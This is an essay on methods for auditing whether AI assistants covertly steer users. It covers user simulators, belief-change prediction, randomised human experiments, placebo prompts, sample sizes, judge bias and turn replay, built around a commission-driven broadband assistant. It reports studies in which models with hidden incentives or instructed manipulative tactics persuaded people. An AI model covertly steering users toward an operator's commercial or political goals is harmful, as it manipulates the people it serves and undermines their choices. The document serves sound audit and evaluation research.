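Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in τ-bench, a role normally given to a language model. The agent, GPT-5.2, handled the same 165 tasks with these people and with 31 simulators. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulators.

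The simulated customers tended to volunteer their details at once and seldom showed annoyance. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Zhou and colleagues also wrote a prompt telling GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed. The prompt made some features more realistic but lowered the model's score on a 100-point index of overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6.

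These habits could bias a measurement of steering in either direction. A simulated broadband user who mentions video calls, budget and contract length in the first message leaves the assistant little to ask, so the audit will miss any steering done through its questions. A simulated user who never pushes back may accept a recommendation that a real customer would dispute, and the audit will then overestimate steering.

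The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-4o agent succeeded in 67.0% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. An auditor who used a different simulator in each arm could mistake a gap like that for an effect of the assistant.

Seshadri and colleagues also had people in four countries try 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 31% of the time. Some of that second gap is regression to the mean, since the researchers chose those tasks for their failures and a sixth simulated run might have gone better. The average gap between simulated and human results was 11.7 points for speakers of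 Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a simulated audit may be much less accurate for some users than for others.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more encouraging. It covers 909 conversations in maths tutoring and document writing. When simulators were given a profile of the user's background and writing style, their ratings of the assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings. That may be good enough for choosing a tutor, but measuring steering requires a simulated user who changes their mind when a person would.

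### Simulating a change of mind

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't. Eight models played the original poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

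Some models were too stubborn and others too easily convinced. Using several simulators may not cancel out these errors, because the models agreed with one another much more than with people. Real posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in new material, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. An assistant that steers by raising a new consideration might therefore affect simulated users less than real ones. The test used single replies, so it doesn't show how these errors develop over a conversation.

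In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued against each participant's view, usually for four turns, and the participant rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100 after every message. These ratings show which message shifted a participant's belief, although being asked repeatedly may encourage people to stick to their earlier answers.

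The researchers sorted 84 of these records into two groups. In one, 44 people ended up about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. In the other, 40 people moved about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted partly back. The average of 23 points describes neither group well. But the sorting method would have split any set of people in two, so the split is weak evidence of two distinct types.

They then built a simulator that keeps track of its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked statements with a probability attached to each. For the claim that social media makes people stupid, one linked statement might be that short videos reduce attention span. At each turn the simulator works in three steps:

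1. A language model breaks the persuader's message into separate arguments and judges which beliefs each one bears on.
2. A formula raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs. The size of the change depends on the argument's relevance and on whether this simulated person responds most to logic, emotion or authority.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

To test the simulator against people, Moore and colleagues asked 76 participants about one claim and its related beliefs before and after a conversation. They started simulated conversations from the same initial beliefs and compared the results with those of people who had started with similar beliefs. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.1429 for the network, 0.1454 for an ordinary language model playing the user, and 0.1450 for a language model that could see the network but didn't use the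 formula. Using one person's result to predict another's gave an error of 0.1507.

Moore and colleagues call this a pilot signal, which seems right, since the best and worst simulators differ by only a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. Beating the human reference is also easier than it sounds. People who start with similar beliefs end up with different ones, so one person is a noisy predictor of another, and a simulator that always gave a typical answer could do better.

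The simulators differed much more when a "naive" persuader only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. The ordinary language model moved 7.6 points further for the naive persuader than for GPT-5, while the network moved 6.9 points less. In one case, GPT-5 couldn't shift the ordinary language model's 3% agreement with government censorship of the internet, but the naive persuader raised it to 92%. Nobody tried the naive persuader on people, though it is hard to believe they would respond like that.

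Such a simulator can also produce the wrong ranking of assistants. Among six persuaders, five of them leading models, the naive persuader ranked second with the ordinary simulator, first with the language model that had access to the network, and last with the network itself.

Another test reversed the direction of the argument. The language model that could see the network went from 1% to 93% agreement that felons should regain the vote when the persuader argued for it, but stayed at 99% when the persuader argued against it. With this simulator, an even-handed assistant would appear to steer people towards restoring felons' voting rights. The average gap between the two directions was 7.7 points for the network, 15.4 for the ordinary simulator and 23.6 for the language model that could see the network.

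### Predicting belief change from the transcript

Instead of simulating a user, an auditor could try reading transcripts for signs of manipulation. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested this with a dataset called PUPPET, for which 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful (for example, to promote risky investments) or meant to benefit the user. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

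The researchers scored every conversation with prompts from four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation and persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief change. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, reached 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in belief change. A detector may correctly identify a message as manipulative, but its score is almost no help in predicting how much the message changed the reader's belief.

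They then gave four language models the transcript and the person's initial rating, and asked for the final rating.

| Model | Correlation with actual change | Average error, in points | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | −1.3 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | +2.8 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | +2.1 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | −0.1 | 21.3 |

The correlations are much better than those of the manipulation scores, but the predictions are still poor. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would give a root-mean-square error of about 22. Adding each person's age, personality and other details didn't consistently help. The task was also easier than simulating a user, because the transcripts contained the real person's messages, which may show that they are changing their mind.

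What matters for a steering estimate is how the errors differ between arms:

estimated effect = true effect + (average error in the actual arm − average error in the baseline arm)

If Llama predicts 2.8 points too much in both arms, the error cancels out. But its predictions were worse when the hidden incentive was harmful, because it overestimated how far people would move. Suppose beliefs rise by 6 points with a commission-driven assistant and 2 points with the baseline, so the true effect is 4 points. If the predictor overestimates the rise by 5 points in the first arm and 1 point in the second, the auditor will report an effect of 8 points.

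A predictor with a small average error can still get the effect wrong. Errors of +3 in one arm and −3 in the other average to zero but create a 6-point effect where there is none. A predictor that reacts half as strongly as people do in both arms would turn a true effect of 4 into 2. In a live simulation, errors can also build up, because an overly agreeable reply at the second turn gives the assistant an opening that a real user wouldn't have.

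### Randomising real people

Human experiments avoid these errors, but their results depend on what the control group does. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments in the UK, the US and India on public policy, investments and health supplements. In two of the three arms, people talked for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In the "explicit" arm, its prompt also included instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. In the "non-explicit" arm, its prompt instead included an instruction not to deceive anyone. The control group read cards that also favoured one side.

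The experiments had no arm with balanced information or an assistant without a goal. They therefore measure what a persuasive conversation adds to persuasive reading, which is probably smaller than the conversation's effect relative to a neutral source.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who show it divided by the share who don't. If 20% of card readers and 33% of chat users switch sides, the odds are 0.25 and 0.49, and the odds ratio is about 2, although the shares differ by only 13 percentage points. If the control group had read a balanced leaflet and only 10% had switched, the same chat would have an odds ratio of 4.4.

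On investments, both chats were significantly better than the cards at switching people's preferred fund, strengthening an existing preference, and getting people to stake bonus money on their choice. On public policy, both were better at changing or strengthening beliefs and at getting people to sign a petition, but not at getting them to donate. On health, only the explicit arm was better than the cards at switching people's preference, and the non-explicit arm was worse than the cards at strengthening one. The health cards were written as customer reviews and were unusually persuasive, so the control group may account for some of the difference between domains.

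In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies in the explicit arm contained a manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% in the non-explicit arm, but policy outcomes did not differ significantly between the two arms. Because people were randomly assigned to the arms, this is fairly good evidence that the extra cues added little persuasive power.

The results for individual cues are harder to interpret. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, and disparaging others with more. But the model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. When Akbulut and colleagues used synthetic participants instead of people, the model produced more manipulative cues in both arms, which they attribute to differences in how the two kinds of participant interact with it. A simulator can therefore distort the assistant's behaviour as well as the user's.

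Studies with real participants still need a control group. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), the chatbot nearly always argued against the participant's initial position. Someone who carelessly rates a policy at 95 is likely to rate it lower the second time even if the chatbot has no effect, and a before-and-after comparison would count that drop as persuasion.

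What participants know beforehand can also affect how much a chatbot persuades them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them, and showing them its instructions, reduced persuasion on all 60 political issues tested. *Just the Facts* (2026) found no detectable reduction when people heard that an AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, but its 95% interval ran from 6 points less persuasion to 2.5 points more. Both results could easily be right. An auditor studying a secret commission should therefore keep it secret until the end and then explain it, as Shen and colleagues did with their hidden incentives. Ethical limits on deception rule out testing the most harmful cases.

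### Forced conversations and ordinary use

In most persuasion experiments, the participant has to play the user. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertisements this way. In their first experiment, 12,988 people talked to a chatbot, watched an advert, or did something unrelated to politics. The immigration question was whether immigrants living in the US illegally should pay the lower, in-state fees at state colleges. Chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points relative to a video unrelated to politics, and a 30-to-60-second advert raised it by 13.5 points.

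On the second issue, the chatbot argued against a higher minimum wage and raised opposition by 13.6 points. A technical fault stopped the advert from loading, so the researchers used a result from an earlier study for comparison. That study had found an effect of 9.7 points, which fell to 5.9 after the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The adjustment raises the chatbot's advantage from 3.9 points to 7.7, so the immigration result, which didn't rely on an earlier study, is more reliable.

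An earlier paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Everyone in both arms of the advert experiment receives the message, so the experiment compares persuasion per person reached. It does not address Tappin's question of how many voters would agree to chat.

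In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) let the conversations arise naturally. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

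Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no policy question, those shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

The 1 point is an average over everyone who had the covert chatbot, including people who rarely or never brought up the policy. If one user in ten had discussed it, and the chatbot had no effect on the rest, the average effect among those who did would be 10 points. The 1-point average is still the right figure for the total effect on public opinion, which is small, but it would be a poor guide to the effect of covert persuasion on people who do ask about the subject.

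For the same reason, the result doesn't carry over to the broadband assistant, whose users come to the website to choose a plan, so every conversation gives it a chance to promote S. The covert persuader in the eBook experiment was also deployed in a shop, and it had a large effect.

### Simulate to screen, then randomise people

Simulations are cheap enough to cover hundreds of prompts and topics, whereas human experiments can cover only a few. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators and then checking a smaller set of tasks with people. An auditor of steering could do this as follows:

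1. **Test the simulator first.** Put the same assistant in both arms and check that the difference is close to zero. Then try a persuader that only repeats its claim, and swap the direction of the argument. A simulator that gives in to repetition, or moves much more easily one way than the other, isn't fit for this purpose.
2. **Screen many scenarios.** Use at least two simulators from different developers, each playing the user in both arms. Tell them to reveal information gradually, and check their messages against some from real users.
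3. **Choose scenarios for people.** Take the ones with the largest simulated effects, plus a random sample of all the scenarios. The random sample can reveal steering that the simulators missed.
4. **Randomise people between the same two arms.** If 22% pick S in the baseline arm, detecting a rise to 34% with 80% power takes about 220 people per arm. Detecting a rise to 23% takes about 27,000, unless the auditor can reduce the noise by using each person's initial preference.
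5. **Use the human results to correct the simulated average.** Suppose the simulated effect averages 9 points over 40 scenarios. In eight of them, chosen at random, it averages 10 points with simulators and 5 with people. The simulators are 5 points too high, so the corrected average is 4 points. The scenarios chosen for their large simulated effects shouldn't enter this calculation, because they would make the simulators look worse than they are overall.

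## Subtracting the change that any rewording would cause

In the broadband example, the commission prompt raised the share of replies recommending plan S from 21% to 48%. But the two prompts also differ in wording and length, and a model's replies vary even when the prompt stays the same. The change that comes from resampling, or from a rewording that keeps the meaning, is called the noise floor. An auditor needs to know its size before attributing the increase to the commission.

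An auditor who claims only that the deployed prompt steers users doesn't need to subtract the effect of rewording, because the wording is part of what the operator deployed. The 27 points are then subject only to ordinary sampling error. To claim that the commission steers users, the auditor has to show that a similar edit about something else wouldn't have had much the same effect.

### One edit changes several things

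*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes every such edit as a compound treatment, because it combines the thing the researcher wants to change with the words that express it. Causal inference usually assumes that all versions of a treatment have the same effect, but prompts violate that assumption. A researcher can make a patient female by swapping the pronouns or by writing "patient gender: female", and a model may respond differently to the two. "The effect of gender" is then an average over wordings, and the researcher has to specify which wordings it includes.

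One study used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender had no bearing on the diagnosis. Swapping the gendered words changed 14.9% of the answers from a small version of DeepSeek-R1, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. The first rate alone would suggest serious gender bias, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. In a larger version of the model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a statistically significant difference of 1.4 percentage points, which is much smaller than the raw 7.4%.

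The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the targeted edit does. When paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens in a patient's description, Llama 3.1 8B reversed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. When they changed 60% of the tokens, it reversed 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the share of tokens the targeted edit changed and asked GPT-5.2 to paraphrase the original while changing the same share, to within half a percentage point. If none of 50 attempts met that target, they used the closest one that didn't exceed the targeted edit's share.

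They also tried two simpler comparisons. One adds a fixed, irrelevant sentence to the start of the original prompt, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." The other repeatedly samples answers to the unchanged prompt, which shows how much they vary by chance.

With these tools they revisited MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions that earlier researchers had used to argue that models respond to gender and writing style when they shouldn't. They ran 120 tests, combining four edits (swapping gender, removing it, adding hesitant phrases and adding colourful language) with three yes-or-no questions, two Llama models and five measures of change. After correction for the number of tests, the edit produced a larger change than the matched paraphrase in only 5 of them, all involving colourful language and the smaller model.

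Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 changed the answers more than resampling did, but 12 of those 14 did not change them detectably more than paraphrasing did. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of that drop may come from differences between the two statistical tests. With only 100 descriptions, the tests could also have missed modest effects, though they did detect large ones. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender reversed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's.

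### Flip rate, divergence and direction

The simplest of the five measures is the flip rate, the share of prompts for which the edit changes the answer:

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[ f(pᵢ) ≠ f(pᵢ′) ]

Here f(pᵢ) is the model's answer to prompt i, pᵢ′ is the edited prompt, and the bracket equals 1 if the answers differ and 0 otherwise. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer is still "yes", so the flip rate usually doesn't reflect the change.

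The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) works on the probabilities themselves. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, using the KL divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

With logarithms to base 2, Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The drop from 95% to 85% gives a JSD of 0.02. Unlike KL divergence, JSD is the same in either order and is never infinite. For the assistant that never recommends plan P, it is 0.11.

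Neither measure shows direction. For that, Yang and colleagues use a regression with a signed variable:

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

Δᵢ is the change in the log-odds of a chosen answer, and εᵢ is noise. dᵢ is +1 for an edit in one direction and −1 for the reverse edit. The estimate of β is the average of Δᵢ after reversing its sign wherever dᵢ is −1. With the mirrored commission prompts, dᵢ would be +1 for commission on S and −1 for commission on R.

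A test on 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses shows how much the choice of measure matters. The model had to decide which profession each person belonged to, and d was +1 when the edit made a man into a woman. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, compared with matched paraphrases:

| Measure | Result | Notices shifts that leave the answer unchanged | Shows direction |
|---|---|---|---|
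| Flip rate | 0.7 points higher | No | No |
| JSD | 0.005 higher | Yes | No |
| Signed coefficient β | −0.485 | Yes | Yes |

All three results are statistically significant, but only the last shows that the model associates women with nursing. A β of −0.485 cuts the odds of "professor" by 38%. The flip rate is tiny because the model gave one answer such a high probability for most of the biographies that a shift of this size seldom changed it. In a smaller sample of 1,724 biographies with Qwen3-8B, the flip rate was no longer significant, while JSD and β still were.

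Two edits can also have the same flip rate but different net effects on the recommendation. Suppose a harmless rewording of the broadband prompt changes the recommendation in 14 of 100 conversations, 7 towards S and 7 away from it. The commission prompt also changes 14, but 12 towards S and 2 away. Subtracting one flip rate from the other gives zero, although the commission produced a net shift of 10 percentage points towards S.

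Yang and colleagues reanalysed DiscrimEval, a test of bias in decisions such as approving an application. On Llama 3.1 70B, changing the person described from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. No demographic change moved the answers significantly more than a matched paraphrase did. This result is weakened because the measures used don't record which way an answer moved, so a consistent shift towards "yes" could go undetected when paraphrases shift answers in both directions. An auditor of steering should compare the average shifts with their signs kept.

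### A paraphrase is also a choice

The choice of comparison affects the results, and a sceptic could object that the paraphrase is as arbitrary as the comparison it replaces. On the question of managing at home, colourful language reversed 17 percentage points more of the smaller Llama's answers than matched paraphrases did, and 26 points more than the fixed sentence did. For the larger Llama, the differences were 2 and 10 points. The fixed sentence is the more lenient comparison because it changes far fewer tokens than a colourful rewrite does.

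A paraphrase baseline can be too strict if the paraphrases alter the meaning. One patient had written a short message about arm pain after sneezing. To match the colourful version, GPT-5.2 expanded it and added that the pain was "more of an ache than a sharp stab", a detail that a doctor might act on. Changes like this raise the noise floor, which may hide real effects. Large edits were also hard to match. When the target was above 20% of tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within the tolerance, and the rest changed too little. The gender results are more reliable because 98% of those paraphrases matched.

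Yang and colleagues accept that the paraphrase is "one specific choice of null". They argue that any claim about a particular factor needs some reference distribution, and that a non-significant result means "indistinguishable from this reference", not "no effect". That seems right, and it makes the null a baseline like any other.

### Placebos for a conversation

A placebo edit is the dialogue equivalent of a matched paraphrase. It adds about as much text in the same place but leaves out the suspected cause. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, show how much the result depends on what the placebo contains. Six small open models answered a question, received some inserted text, and answered again. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that they changed.

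| Inserted text | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six lines stating a wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

The experts appear to have an effect of 69.1 points when compared with the request to double-check, but they add only 12.9 points when compared with the same wrong answer attributed to no one. Most of the effect came from repeating the answer.

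The commission prompt has a similar problem, because it mentions S by name. A placebo about the website's opening hours would leave the effect of that mention in the result. A better placebo says something irrelevant about S, such as that its provider has an office in Denver. Comparing the two placebos shows how much the mention alone contributes.

Nonsense text is a poor placebo because it can change a model's behavior. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) gave models two conflicting instructions and put scrambled Latin before the second. The Latin changed which instruction the models followed, and Qwen models sometimes used it as a heading. Ordinary boilerplate can have an effect too. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) repeated a simulated financial agent's instructions at every step, and the probability that its output matched the intended persona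 rose from 66.5% to 87.3%. Repeating a legal notice of the same length instead, as a placebo, lowered the probability to 62.7%. The reminder's effect is 20.8 points against no reminder and 24.6 against the placebo, so subtracting a placebo can make the estimated effect larger. Matching for length matters just as much when an auditor replaces a whole reply with a placeholder, as in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026).

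One placebo isn't enough to measure the noise floor. Suppose the auditor writes ten placebos, collects 200 replies with each, and finds that the share recommending S has a standard deviation of 5 points across the ten. Sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. Differences in wording contribute the other √(5² − 2.9²) ≈ 4.1 points, and collecting more replies to the same prompts won't reduce that. A 5-point effect from a single wording of the commission instruction would be unconvincing even with a million replies. With ten wordings of the instruction and ten placebos, the standard error of the difference falls to about 5 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 2.2 points, provided the ten instructions vary about as much as the placebos. The 27-point effect would be much larger than the noise in either case.

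The noise floor can be much higher for whole conversations than for single replies, because small differences accumulate. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) had GPT-4o-mini extend a text over 30 steps. Two undisturbed runs from the same start ended in different groups of similar texts about 35% of the time. Inserting up to 400 tokens partway through raised that to about 67%, so roughly half of the apparent effect was chance. These loops had no user, so the 35% is weak evidence about chats, but a chat audit also needs to compare undisturbed runs with each other.

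For an audit of the broadband assistant, this leads to the following procedure:

1. Write several versions of the suspect instruction and as many placebos, matched for length, position and mentions of S.
2. Run complete conversations with every version, many times each, alternating between arms and keeping the deployed sampling settings.
3. Give each conversation one direction score, such as whether the user picked S.
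4. Average the scores for each prompt. Differences among the placebos show the noise floor, and the difference between the two sets of prompts estimates the effect of the instruction.
5. Name the main outcome in advance and correct the others for the number of tests.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, could reduce noise in the second step, but Miller (2024) advises against it in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* because it changes the behaviour under study. Suppose the commission raises the chance of recommending S from 21% to 30% while R stays at 40%. At temperature zero, a model that makes this choice in a single token would recommend R every time in both arms, so the effect would disappear.

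### How many conversations

For an outcome that is either 1 or 0, the number of independent conversations needed in each arm is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected rates in the two arms, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists). To detect a rise from 20% to 25%:

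n = 2.8² × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

This covers only the luck of who picks S under a fixed pair of prompts. The wording noise comes on top.

Independence is hard to satisfy because turns from the same conversation resemble each other. An auditor with 109 conversations of ten turns has 1,090 turns in each arm, but fewer independent observations. The usual adjustment, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, divides the count by the design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the 1,090 turns are equivalent to about 198 independent observations. That is enough to detect a rise of about 12 points rather than 5. In Miller's analysis of a reading test with several questions per passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

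The same applies to conversations that share a starting scenario or a user. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) handles this by resampling whole groups when calculating a confidence interval. Running each scenario in both arms and analysing the differences also helps, because a scenario that favours S in one arm probably favours it in the other.

Rerunning the same scenarios can reduce the smallest detectable difference only so far. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces it from 13.2 points to 7.5. His formula implies that even unlimited reruns would only reduce it to about 6.6, so an auditor would need new scenarios to detect smaller differences.

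Running many tests also requires more data. An auditor who checks five plans on four outcomes runs 20 tests. If the assistant steers nobody and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 64%. The Bonferroni correction, which Yang and colleagues used, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.25% here. Detecting the rise from 20% to 25% at that threshold takes about 2,080 conversations per arm, nearly twice as many as at the 5% threshold.

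Holm's method, which Chandrahas includes, gives the same protection with somewhat more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more permissive, which suits a broad screen. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags, which is reasonable if the auditor plans to retest them.

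### When the judge makes different mistakes in each arm

Most large audits use a language model to score the conversations, and no sample size corrects its mistakes. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of real recommendations of S and correctly rejects 90% of other replies. True rates of 21% and 48% would come out as 26.8% and 48.4%, so a 27-point effect would look like 21.6 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the correction:

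true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The auditor estimates sensitivity and specificity, the two 90% figures, from replies that people have also labelled. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that if these rates are the same in both arms, a judge that does better than chance shrinks the measured effect but keeps its sign.

As with predictions of belief change, the judge's errors are most dangerous when they differ between arms. The commission prompt might make the assistant speak warmly of S without recommending it, and the judge might count some of those replies as recommendations. Suppose the true rate is 21% in both arms, but the judge wrongly flags 13% of the other replies in the commission arm and 3% in the plain arm. The audit would then show about 8 points of steering even though there was none.

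Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a similar problem in a study of whether pressure makes models assert things about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. The automatic scorer had a high overall F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.916 out of 1. Its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the prompts, although with 48 replies per prompt this variation could have been chance. In a larger comparison of the same cases under different prompts, one form of pressure raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to a second model used as the reference, and the true value of that smaller increase could be zero. No person labelled the replies, so the study can't show which estimate was right, but it does show that a high overall score doesn't validate a comparison.

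To correct this, people can label a random sample from each arm, and the auditor can then subtract the difference in the judge's average errors. The sample can't be tiny. When Crayton corrected another comparison using 48 labelled replies per arm, the 95% interval ran from −15 to +20 points. An auditor also can't reuse error rates from an earlier audit, because they can depend on the conversations the judge reads, as *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues.

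This correction is still needed when a study reports that the judge usually agrees with people. In simulations from Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the risk of a false finding on rating scales was highest when some common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect".

Blinding removes one source of unequal error. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false labels about which model wrote a text shifted judges' preference scores by up to 50 percentage points. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels also changed the scores of identical research proposals. The judge should therefore see the conversations in shuffled order, without the system prompt or the names of the model and arm. Crayton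 recommends also hiding the hypothesis and the expected direction from the people or models that check the judge. Blinding is never complete, because an assistant that praises S in every message reveals which arm it is in, so the auditor still needs human labels from both arms.

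## Replacing one turn and replaying the rest

Comparing whole conversations can show that an assistant moved users 12 points towards S, but not which of its replies did so. The broadband assistant spoke three times before the user chose. It asked about video calls, explained upload speed, and compared the prices of R and S. To test one of these turns, an auditor changes it, lets the conversation run on, and checks whether the ending changes:

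1. Choose an assistant turn in a recorded conversation and keep everything before it.
2. Put a different reply in its place.
3. Have the same model, with the same system prompt and sampling settings, write all the later assistant replies again.
4. Either keep the user's later messages as recorded (a replay) or have a user simulator write new ones.
5. Score the end of the conversation for direction.
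6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times, both with the replacement and with the original turn left in place, and subtract one average from the other.

The recorded user's last message picks S in every replay, so the auditor cuts it, ends every branch with the same question ("Which plan should I buy?"), and counts the replies that recommend S. Suppose S is recommended in 48% of 200 replays with the original explanation of upload speed and 31% of 200 replays with a replacement. Relative to that replacement, and with the user's later messages held fixed, the explanation raised the share of replies recommending S by 17 percentage points (95% interval about 8 to 26). This estimate excludes any effect the explanation had by changing the user's next message.

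### Rerunning the original turn

Replays with the replacement turn should be compared with reruns that keep the original turn, not with the recorded ending. Suppose only the third turn affects the recommendation, and 40% of the replies the model might draw there lead to S. The recorded reply happened to be one of them. The auditor replaces the first turn, and 40% of the replays recommend S. Compared with the recording, replacing the first turn seems to lower the rate of S by 60 points, from 100% to 40%, but the drop comes entirely from redrawing the third turn. Reruns that keep the first turn and redraw everything after it also recommend S 40% of the time, so the correct effect is zero.

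Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes this problem in a tool for finding which step made an AI agent fail. Shah blames the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, which is the last point where a different draw could still have changed the outcome. The chosen step can change as the auditor runs more replays, because smaller effects at later steps become detectable. Rerunning the original turn avoids this difficulty.

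The reruns also test whether the replay works. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, then restored them and continued with a fixed script instead of a model. At a failure rate of 20%, the restored copies of each state always matched one another, but in 20 of the 24 states they differed from the original run because the saved files left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. A saved chat can similarly lack the date, a web page the assistant had looked up, or its notes on the user.

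An auditor replaying conversations with a commercial model shouldn't expect identical text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resubmitted identical requests to one hosted model with the same random seed, and none of four comparisons reproduced the earlier reply. The auditor can instead check whether the model recommends S about as often in unedited replays of many conversations as it does in the recordings.

### Replacing replies in failed tasks

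*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* applies replay to conversations in which a simulated user reveals a task, such as a maths problem or a program to write, piece by piece. The score, from 0 to 1, measures success at the task. The tasks involve no opinion or preference to change, so the results show that a model's earlier replies affect its later work, but not how much they would influence a person.

The researchers first replaced every earlier assistant reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose by .027 (95% interval .013 to .041), from .550 to .577. Scores rose by .223 on tasks that required calling software functions but fell by .133 on programming tasks.

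Scores may have risen because a shorter history is easier to work with. To test this, the researchers repeated the placeholder in 264 of the conversations until it had as many words as the reply it replaced. The short version raised scores by .069 and the length-matched version by .068. The interval for the difference runs from −.039 to .035, so length explains little of the effect, though it could still account for a few hundredths.

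They then replaced one turn at a time, but only in conversations that had gone badly. For tasks marked right or wrong, this meant the model had succeeded when given the whole task at once and failed when given it in pieces. For tasks with graded scores, it meant the model had scored at least .10 worse when given the task in pieces. This left 977 conversations. The researchers chose up to eight for each pairing of model and task, 237 in total, and tested about six turns in each.

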